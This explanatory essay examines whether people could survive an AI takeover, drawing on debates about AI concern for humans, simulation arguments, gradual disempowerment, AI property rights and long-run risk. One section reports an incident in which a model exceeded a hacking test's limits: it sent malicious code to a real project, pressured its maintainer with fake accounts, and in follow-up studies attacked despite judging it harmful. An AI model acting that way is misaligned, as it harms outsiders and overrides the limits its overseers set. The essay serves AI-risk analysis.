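In the discussion of Soares's post, Paul Christiano objected that Soares hadn't said how much the AI would gain by killing people. Christiano guessed that it would get between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The main drawback of sparing people would be delay. Christiano considered industrial expansion a more important and more plausible cause of death than the Dyson sphere, and keeping Earth habitable in the meantime might slow the AI down by about a month.

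In notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt similarly estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

A rough calculation shows why a month costs so little. A spacecraft that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach places that are now about 16 billion light years away. Each year of waiting shrinks this distance by about one light year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses

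$$\frac{3 \times 1}{16 \times 10^{9}} \approx 2 \times 10^{-10}$$

of everything within reach, and a month loses about one part in 60 billion. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, so the month costs the AI roughly a sixteenth of one galaxy.

A sixteenth of a galaxy is around six billion stars, and whether giving that up seems a small loss depends on how the AI weighs its aims. If it counts every star equally, it will keep people alive only if it wants that more than six billion stars. If it divides its resources among many aims, as a government divides its budget, it needs to give only a billionth of the total to keeping people alive. "Slight concern" in this debate usually means that kind of share.

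Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting landscapes, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they don't believe in. He therefore thought it very hard to be confident that an AI wouldn't care about people at all. He could imagine arguments that lowered the chance of an AI caring slightly to 50%, but not to 10%.

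The two sides partly agree. Greenblatt also expects that everyone would die if AIs held all power and had no reason to keep people alive. Soares said that he was "not trying to argue with high confidence" that people won't get a small future somewhere, such as on an asteroid turned into a computer. They disagree most about how likely an AI is to have a slight reason to spare people.

### Where might slight concern come from?

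The most direct source of such a reason is training on human writing. Vladimir Nesov suggests in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that AIs might pick up most people's reluctance to let a civilisation die out. If we discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, few of us would let it die out when we could save it safely and with almost no resources. Nesov also thinks AIs would have little reason to treat us as we treat farm animals. Factory farms cause suffering because somebody profits from the animals, and a superintelligence would have no such use for us.

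One reader objected that people's bad record with weaker groups counts against expecting AIs to keep people alive. Another replied that people do spend something on endangered species, and that the same fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to keep humanity alive. The record gives some reason to expect slight concern for weaker groups, but also to expect that other interests often outweigh it.

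Soares doubts that the concern would carry over to AIs at all. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human kindness is full of particular details, because evolution selected for having descendants and produced kindness only indirectly. A very different mind would fill in those details differently, and the result might be nothing we would recognise as kind. This argument is weakened by the fact that developers train AIs to imitate human writing and then to behave well towards users, which should make some resemblance more likely than if they picked minds at random. But a system can learn to write kindly without kindness becoming one of its aims.

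Yudkowsky and Soares say the same in the online supplements to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they answer "Not in the way that matters". They argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it could have many reasons for acting nicely. It could also have slightly human-like preferences that do people no good. For example, it might enjoy human conversation but build chatbots to provide it.

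Other civilisations could also give an AI a reason to keep people alive. If it later met aliens who cared about people, they might pay it for having kept some. Soares found it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, though most people wouldn't call that being left alone.

Some researchers also expect the AI to make deals with civilisations it will never meet. Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, in which each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. Suppose a distant civilisation kept control of its own AIs and feels sorry for those that didn't. It might use some of its resources for whatever our AI wants, in exchange for AIs of this sort sparing their makers. Christiano takes such arguments seriously when sparing people would take so few resources. Soares said that one version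 of the idea had seemed like mumbo-jumbo whenever he looked at it closely. Even if the reasoning is sound, the distant civilisation has to exist, predict our AI correctly, and prefer rescuing humans to every other use of its resources.

The AI might also be cautious because it can't rule out being in a simulation. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Nick Bostrom later discussed it under the name "anthropic capture". Roughly, a civilisation that has kept control of its AIs runs simulations in which an AI believes it has taken over the world. If the simulated AI spares its people, the civilisation rewards it with resources in the real world. An AI that really has taken over can't tell that it isn't one of the simulated ones, so it also has a reason to spare people.

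Let p be the probability the AI gives to being in such a simulation, B the reward, and k the cost of sparing people. Sparing them pays if

$$p \times B > (1 - p) \times k$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is a millionth of all resources and sparing people uses a billionth. Then p has to be only about 0.1% for sparing them to be worthwhile to the AI. So this argument also depends mostly on sparing people taking so few resources. However, the AI must also believe the promise, and Matolcsi acknowledged that the surviving humans might later not want to keep it.

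An AI that accepted this reasoning could keep people alive without caring about them. It would be acting to protect itself or to get something in return, and it would provide only what it expected the simulators to reward.

### Why slight concern might not be enough

Greenblatt gives a slight motive to keep people alive a 20% chance of failing, partly because AIs might never get round to acting on it. People and organisations are bad at carrying out very small aims that need few resources and have little to do with their main work. Someone may sincerely want to send an old neighbour a postcard and not do it for ten years. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this, because they could have the capacity to give even minor aims proper attention.

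Impatience is a bigger problem for the arithmetic. The cost of a month's delay is tiny only if the AI doesn't mind waiting. Suppose that a result loses a tenth of its value to the AI for each year it has to wait. A month's delay then costs nearly 1%, almost ten million times as much as a billionth, and slight concern won't cover it. (Greenblatt adds that very impatient AIs are less likely to take over in the first place, because they would care less about what they gained by it.)

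Competition has a similar effect. If several AIs are fighting each other, one that gets ahead by a few days may win a much larger share of everything, even though the AIs as a group would lose almost nothing by waiting. Christiano considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI would probably gain a decisive lead early. If Soares is right, competition is less of a danger to humanity than Christiano thought.

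Even an AI that acts on its concern for people may not keep them alive in a way they would welcome, because the options that use fewer resources are less attractive to them.

| What the AI preserves | Cost to the AI | What happens to people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Earth in a livable state | Probably under a billionth of its resources | They could live much as before |
| People in a shelter | Less than preserving Earth | They survive, but oceans and wildlife may not |
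| Brain scans, run on a computer | Perhaps a trillionth or less | Their bodies die, and opinions differ on whether they survive |
| Human genes and cultural records | Almost nothing | They die, and the AI creates new people later |

The first three rows follow Greenblatt's notes. Nesov raised the fourth in the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*: a superintelligence unwilling to give up many resources rebuilds humanity from genetic data and internet archives. An AI that barely cared about people might well choose whichever outcome satisfied that concern with the fewest resources. Soares doesn't count it as survival if an AI replaces people with an "improved" copy, much as people who love nature might redesign it to their own taste.

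Estimates of how many people would survive differ partly because researchers define survival differently. A researcher who counts stored scans as survivors will expect a far higher number than one who counts only living bodies, even if they agree about everything the AI does.

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic than Christiano and Greenblatt. Their two central reasons in *Its Favorite Things* are that people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They don't mean their book's title as a claim of complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend's life but leave them paralysed.

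The warning is a good reason not to drink the poison, but it gives no evidence about how often the doctor succeeds. Shulman objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the galaxies. A confident prediction of death therefore has to be right about death, even if Soares thinks losing the galaxies would be nearly as bad. Soares answered that the likely alternatives, such as a copy of one's brain in an alien zoo, are ones most people would call death anyway.

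### Do current models act on what they say?

No current AI has the kind of power these arguments are about. But researchers can check whether models that recognise a harm also avoid causing it, and an accident in July 2026 gave them a case to study. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack. The model's task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had internet access. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs.

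In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the incident without internet access. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it about the maintainer.

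After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked a simpler one, whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between words and actions in only three models.

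In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

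These experiments support the reply above that a model can give the right answer about a harm and then act as if it had never considered it. So kind words in a conversation are poor evidence of what an AI would do while pursuing a goal. The experiments also bear on the simulation argument, which works only if an AI becomes more careful when it suspects it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded on weak grounds that its target was simulated, and used that as a reason to go ahead.

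These tests settle very little about whether AIs with all the power would spare people. All of them were hacking exercises, and the researchers relied heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning. A model can also judge that an attack would harm someone without caring about that person. Most importantly, a model that held back could fail its task, and so give up much of what it was trying to achieve. The argument that people would survive concerns an AI that would give up only a billionth of what it wants by sparing them. An AI that won't fail a task to avoid harming someone might still make that much smaller sacrifice.

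### Is the balance too fine?

According to the "knife's edge" objection to Nesov's forecast, AIs might care slightly about people, but probably not by just the right amount for people to survive without power. The first reader to comment on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise called this outcome "a very fragile equilibrium".

Whether the balance is delicate depends on how one measures concern. One measure is the share of its resources that an AI would give up for people. Suppose people die if that share is below one in a billion and regain some power if it is above one in a thousand. These limits are invented, though the lower one roughly matches the estimated share needed to preserve Earth. As shares of humanity's yearly income of about $100 trillion, they would be $100,000 and $100 billion.

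On an ordinary scale from 0 to 1, the band between them is very narrow:

$$10^{-3} - 10^{-9} \approx 0.001$$

It takes up a tenth of one per cent of the scale. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to each factor of ten. If concern could lie anywhere from a trillionth to 1, the scale covers twelve factors of ten and the band covers six of them:

$$\frac{\log_{10} 10^{-3} - \log_{10} 10^{-9}}{\log_{10} 1 - \log_{10} 10^{-12}} = \frac{6}{12} = 50\%$$

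The ordinary scale is a poor guide. If every point on it were equally likely, there would be a 99.9% chance that AIs gave people more than a thousandth of everything and only a one-in-a-billion chance that they let everyone die, which nobody in this debate believes. A logarithmic scale is more natural when people disagree even about the number of zeros, but the band covers 50% of it only because of where the scale starts. If the scale started at 10^−30, the band would cover only 20%.

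A logarithmic scale also can't include zero, which is roughly how much concern Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have. If there is a 90% chance of no concern at all, and the remaining 10% is spread evenly over the twelve factors of ten, the band gets only 5%. Greenblatt instead gives 85% to at least slight concern and 30% to concern above one part in a thousand, which leaves 55% for the range in between. The band's probability therefore depends much less on its width than on the chance that an AI doesn't care at all.

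Neither end of the band is fixed. At the upper end, an AI that cares more about people won't necessarily give them power. Parents may care about a two-year-old more than about anything else and still not let the child drive. An AI could devote a tenth of the galaxies to people's welfare and still make every important decision itself, so the band of survival without power might extend far above one part in a thousand.

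The lower end depends on how much an AI would lose by keeping people alive. For the impatient AI described earlier, a month's delay means a loss of nearly 1%, which is above the illustration's upper limit. An AI that gave people one-thousandth of its concern would therefore let Earth become uninhabitable, though it might still scan people's brains first if that took less time.

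## Could people without power survive for long?

AIs might spare people in the year they gain power and still let them die a century later. One reader of David Denkenberger's poll thought most outcomes between extinction and human control couldn't last. The reader believed that people who are powerless, worthless and in the way of those in power soon end up dead.

This claim combines three questions: how likely a world of powerless survivors is to come about, whether anyone able to end it would gain by doing so, and whether it would survive accidents, wars among AIs, and slow changes that nobody decides on. An outcome is stable if nobody able to end it has reason to, and small disturbances don't end it. It can be both unlikely and stable. A tossed coin rarely lands on its edge, but one that does may stay there until somebody knocks the table. So the "knife's edge" objection and Levin's argument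 that death tolls cluster at the extremes are only weak evidence about how long such a world would last once it existed.

The reader's three conditions don't matter equally. A sparrow in a city park has no power and earns nobody any money, but it survives because it is in nobody's way. The claim therefore depends mostly on how much people would be in the AIs' way, and whether that would increase or decrease over time.

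### What happens when nobody needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the most detailed case for decline. They begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is deliberate action, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But they think it matters more that these systems have always needed people in order to function. This is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without them.

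In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Most people can buy things because somebody will pay for their work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the wages stop. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that let AI decide. Fewer people train for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers even more reason to use AI.

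Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and they may stage a coup against a ruler who mistreats the population they come from. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives off AI profits to a "rentier state", which gets its money from oil or a similar source and so has less need to listen to its citizens. AI police could also detect and stop a revolt before it started.

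Ideas have also needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which has limited the harm it can do. If AIs could pass such an ideology to each other, it could keep spreading however many people it harmed.

If people no longer earned wages, a healthy government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for everything, just when the state had stopped depending on them. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A loss of influence in one area would therefore speed up losses in the others, even if every AI followed its instructions.

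Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two stages of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs, because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because nobody maintains the supply chains they rely on. People without power can survive for long only if the first stage doesn't lead to the second.

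The step from losing power to extinction is the least developed part of the argument. The paper concludes only that extinction "could plausibly" follow, since a good human life takes substantial resources. It quotes a much more definite forecast by Andrew Critch, who put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover at 50%. He gave a 40% chance that the handover happens in the 2030s and the last people die in the 2040s. These are personal estimates, and the dates don't follow from the argument about wages and taxes.

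Rentier states are also better evidence that people would lose political influence than that they would die. Qatar's citizens have little influence over their rulers, yet the state spends generously on them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But the rulers of both countries are human, with relatives and friends among the citizens, and neither country could run without human workers.

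### A comfortable period, then scarcity

In the interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed" and described what might happen when people no longer are. At first they might hardly notice the change. Goods and services would get cheaper and better, and people might live in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grew around them.

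The danger comes once that economy has doubled enough times for land, energy or some other basic resource to run short. Duvenaud imagines a small group living contentedly on an acre of land. The rest of society begins to see them as criminally wasteful, since the same acre and sunlight could support millions of virtual beings who seem more deserving. In this account, people die because someone has found a better use for the resources they need to live, even if nobody hates them.

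Duvenaud expects political trouble sooner. If a third of the population has no work, those people will have plenty of time to block roads and demand a larger income, and governments may restrict their freedoms to keep order. Today, one person can usually get richer without making a neighbour poorer, but if everyone lives on payments from a fixed fund, each group has a reason to argue that the others deserve less.

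The length of the comfortable period depends on how fast the economy grows. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and Earth receives about 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight, roughly 8,700 times as much. Energy use would have to double about 13 times to reach that level, which would take almost four centuries if it doubled every 30 years, or 13 years if it doubled every year. People would feel the shortage of land and the heat well before then.

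Scarcity on Earth might also pass. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as Earth receives, and once AIs can collect it, the resources that people live on become a negligible share of the total. The most dangerous time could then be when AIs have filled the planet but can't yet easily expand into space. However, this assumes that the AIs leave some energy unused. If they kept growing as fast as possible, they would reach a limit again after another 31 doublings of their energy use, which would take up the Sun's entire output.

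To support his account, Duvenaud, like Barnett, cites the aristocracy's decline during the Industrial Revolution, but he believes that England's landowners ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. He also cites kings, who once owned everything and became figureheads with a small income. The British royal family is evidence against his view of survival, because it lost nearly all its power over several centuries and still lives in palaces, which is close to the comfortable outcome he doubts. French and Russian monarchs fared much worse, so the history of royalty doesn't settle whether people without power survive. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on receiving a small share forever.

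In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Kulveit's paper understates the problem. Even the worst dictators have had to keep enough people alive to work and fight, and to fear a revolt if they went too far. AI would remove both limits. Mowshowitz also expects owners to let their AIs act on their own, since those who check every decision will lose to those who don't. So giving every AI a human owner on paper wouldn't help much.

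Mowshowitz treats the permanent loss of human control and human extinction as separate events. He quotes an estimate by the researcher known as Davidad, who in early 2025 expected an irreversible loss of control within one to five years but extinction only after 10 to 20. On those figures, people would live without power for 5 to 19 years. Davidad expected the delay because robots are hard to build, which fits the view that people are safe as long as AIs need their physical labor. The estimate is one person's guess, and it doesn't explain why AIs with good robots would kill people instead of ignoring them.

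### Does being useless protect people?

Vladimir Nesov draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. AIs would have no use for people as farm animals, and they wouldn't want the work or taxes for which rulers have often oppressed conquered peoples and lower classes. Superintelligent AIs could also keep people from doing any damage, perhaps by giving them no direct access to the physical world, so people would hardly be in the way.

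Nesov thinks people could survive without power indefinitely if the AIs cared slightly about them and were competent enough to stop their own values from drifting, though many people would hate to live like that. Even then, survival would end in the extremely distant future, when energy and matter run down everywhere, including humanity's small share.

One objection is that rulers who don't need workers have no reason to keep any. Farmers raise chickens because people eat them. If factories can grow the same meat without animals, the suffering will end, but most of the chickens will disappear because nobody will pay to breed them. Similarly, an AI able to enslave humanity could probably build machines that work better than slaves. This is a good argument against permanent forced labour, but AIs might keep people for other reasons, just as many people keep cats that don't catch mice. If people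 are useless to AIs, the AIs have less reason to mistreat them but also less reason to keep them, so people's survival depends on whether the AIs have some other reason to keep them.

Endangered species offer a partial test, because people have power over them and usually gain little from saving them. In 1987 only 27 California condors were left, all in captivity. Conservationists bred them and released their descendants, and there are now several hundred. Nesov argues that the species at risk today are mostly the ones that are hard to save, because people don't notice the harm, can't agree on what to do, or have to put up with damage to farms and fisheries. A superintelligence should find it much easier to notice the harm and coordinate a response.

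But people wiped out many species before they began to protect any on a large scale, and organised conservation is less than two centuries old. That is far too short to show that a powerful species will look after a weaker one for thousands of years. The condors' rescue also began when they were almost extinct, and an AI that acted the same way might let nearly everyone die before it began to protect the survivors.

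The history of indigenous peoples is strong evidence against the idea that people are safe if the powerful have no use for them. In much of North America and Australia, settlers wanted the land more than the labour of the people living on it, so they drove those people out or killed them. People under AI rule would be in a similar position as long as they occupied something the AIs wanted.

Indigenous peoples survived, though with terrible losses. Kulveit and colleagues use indigenous cultures in North America as an example of relative disempowerment, since some are now more expressive than ever but have little influence on the states around them. But these peoples could learn the settlers' languages and technology, marry into their families, work for wages, and eventually win allies and votes. Biological humans might never catch up with superintelligent AIs in this way. The comparison is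 therefore better evidence that some people would survive than that everyone would live comfortably, and it covers only about five centuries.

### Property and trade

People might do better if they had something to offer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law could make peace worth more than war to both people and AIs. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them, much as companies can.

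Salib and Goldstein start by noting that an AI is now the property of the company that built it. If the company finds that its AI has the wrong goals, it will want to shut it down or retrain it. The AI therefore has reason to attack first, and people have reason to attack before it does. In their model, each side gets 1,000 points if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking scores higher whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each.

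A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because after a successful takeover there would be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce an ordinary contract, such as one in which an AI trades a vaccine for computing time. In the model, each side earns 3 points per exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned more than the 5,000 points it could have got from a surprise attack, so both do better by continuing to trade.

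The result depends on patience more than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave out discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later gains, and write that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were necessary. But if each exchange is worth only a fraction δ of the one before, then even endless trade is worth no more than

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

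This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that discounts by more than 0.06% from one exchange to the next will prefer a successful surprise attack, no matter how many exchanges it could otherwise have made. The points are invented, so the exact threshold means little, but impatience can defeat this argument as it can defeat an AI's slight concern for people.

Peace and mutual attack are both stable outcomes in the model. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still its best response. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help by showing AIs that people intend to cooperate.

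For people without power, it matters more what happens as AIs grow stronger. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each can then expect 40% from fighting, and prefers any peaceful deal that gives it more. Now suppose instead that the AIs are 99.9% certain to win and that the war would destroy only 1% of resources. Fighting would give them an expected

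$$0.999 \times 0.99 \approx 98.9\%$$

and they would accept peace only if it left people with no more than about 1.1%. That might still be plenty to live on. But people's share falls to zero as victory becomes certain and the war becomes free, and Salib and Goldstein agree that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate. The AIs in this section already hold effectively all power, so they are close to that limit.

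Trade in labour could last longer, since it can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. But Salib and Goldstein point out that this depends on what the AIs are short of. People don't need computer chips to live, so an AI short of chips might pay them to look after its servers and save its own computing for more valuable work. An AI short of energy, which people do need, would do better to take over all the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark". Duvenaud expects the same danger at the same stage of growth.

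Research on trade and peace gives the idea some support. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. They also cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. But in those cities each community had something the other wanted, and neither could get rid of the other without greatly harming itself. So the findings are more relevant to the early years of living with AI than to a time when people have nothing left to sell.

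People who had stopped working would have to rely on property alone. Salib and Goldstein note that American courts enforce the contracts of immigrants and foreign companies that cannot vote. They add that governments seldom tax such groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because this would destroy the gains from dealing with them. They use this to argue that AIs may not need political rights, but the same reasoning could apply to people under AI rule, as long as the AIs gained something from them.

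The Inquisition in Portugal, another of their examples, is less encouraging. It went after rich merchants of Jewish descent because it could seize their wealth. This made foreigners reluctant to lend to Portuguese merchants and badly damaged Portugal's trade, but the Inquisition continued. AIs would probably need some kind of property law for dealing with each other, but it might not protect people. Portugal had property law too, and made an exception for a rich group that couldn't defend itself.

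### Competition and lasting values

Nesov's forecast depends on AIs continuing to care slightly about people, while Mowshowitz expects competition to eliminate any AI that gives up resources for them. In a talk called "Can Goodness Compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone can compete with "locusts" that want to use all resources to multiply as fast as possible. If nobody can, the AIs' original feelings about people hardly matter.

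Readers of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argued about this too. One thought that greedy AIs would outgrow the others unless there was a great deal of coordination to prevent it. Another replied that greater selfishness doesn't always bring greater success, since the head of a trillion-dollar company is usually less ruthless than a mid-level drug dealer. The first reader answered that companies behave better because states and laws make them. If that's right, people's survival could depend on whether AIs build something like a state among themselves and whether its laws cover people.

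The number of rivals may also matter. At a workshop on life after AGI on 14 July 2025 (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*), the political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of GovAI, a research group on AI policy, replied with a model in which two competing states can reach an equilibrium that preserves their citizens' welfare. Two rivals can watch and respond to each other, but with hundreds of AIs, any one might gain by breaking an agreement to leave people alone. Patell's result is therefore more reassuring if only a few AIs end up in charge.

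A single AI, or a few cooperating AIs, might be able to keep the same values for a very long time. In a 2022 report, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals exactly and to run institutions that pursue them for millions of years or more. Human institutions change partly because their members die and the next generation thinks differently. A digital system can store many copies of its goals, compare them, and repair any copy that has changed.

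This kind of lock-in would preserve whatever was there at the start, so either a firm commitment to keep people alive or complete indifference to them could last for a million years. The argument is also only about what is possible. AIs might not choose lock-in, and rivals might not let them achieve it. Holden Karnofsky's influential series of essays about the importance of this century relied on lock-in, but he later described it as one of the series' weakest points. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

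AIs' values may be most at risk before any lock-in, while each generation of AI is designing the next. If each new generation has a 95% chance of keeping the previous one's concern for people, the chance that this concern survives 20 generations is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Nesov thinks the first AGIs might see this danger and pause the development of superintelligence until they know how to pass on their values. One reader found that unlikely and expected AGIs to speed up development, because nothing guarantees that they will be as attached to their current values as many people are to theirs.

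Nobody has yet described a good and lasting outcome in convincing detail. In his *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that he still hadn't seen an especially plausible path on which AIs respect human interests. The best plan seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". In May 2026, the organisers were still asking what good stable states people might hope for, in their announcement of a third workshop, *Upcoming workshop on post-AGI civilizational equilibria*. This isn't strong evidence that there are none, because few people have looked for long. But the case that people without power could survive for long rests on general reasons why they might, without a worked-out account of the laws or institutions that would keep them alive.

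### How small risks add up

Even if the AIs never decide to get rid of people, something else might. Two AIs could fight a war, or an industrial accident could poison the air. If the chance that people die out is p in every year, the chance that they survive t years is

$$S(t) = (1-p)^t$$

If people without power had a 0.1% risk of dying out each year, their chance of surviving 1,000 years would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 0.001% a year, it would be about 99%. Both risks look tiny in a single year, and nobody knows enough about life under AI rule to say which is closer to the truth.

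Over a long enough time, any constant risk becomes fatal. Even at 0.001% a year, the chance of surviving a million years is only about one in 22,000. A risk that falls over time can give a very different result, as these invented examples show:

| Yearly risk | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| Always 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
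| 1% at first, then 5% lower each year than the year before | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 10% in the first year, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third, and so on | 59% | 47% | 24% |

The third row starts with ten times the risk of the first, but after about 200 years it is the better bet. The reason is that its yearly risks add up to a limited total, however long one waits:

$$0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.01 \times 0.95^2 + \dots = \frac{0.01}{0.05} = 0.2$$

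When the yearly risks are small, the chance of surviving all of them is about e raised to minus their total, which here is e^−0.2, or 82%. In the last row, the risk also falls every year, but so slowly that the total grows without limit. People would almost certainly die out eventually, though that might take billions of years.

Nesov and the pessimists disagree largely about which row is right. If AIs settle their conflicts, fix their values and spread into space, the yearly risk could fall quickly towards zero, and people who survived the first few centuries would probably be safe for an extremely long time. If new AIs keep appearing with new goals, each might add another small chance of disaster, and the risk might never fall far enough. Slow changes could also end humanity without a disaster. If each generation were a quarter smaller than the last, the population would shrink from eight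 billion to below 5,000, the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for extinction, in about 50 generations, or around 1,500 years.

Survivors could learn something about their odds from how long they had survived. Suppose they start out thinking that a constant yearly risk of 0.1% and one of 0.001% are equally likely. After 1,000 safe years, they should be 73% confident that the lower figure is right, and after 5,000 safe years, more than 99% confident.

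That reasoning works only if the risk doesn't rise later. In Duvenaud's account it does, because people are safe only until the machine economy runs short of land and energy. Someone living comfortably under AI rule in 2150 couldn't infer much about their future safety from a century of good treatment. They would learn more from how fast the AIs' energy use was doubling, and whether most of that energy had begun to come from beyond Earth.
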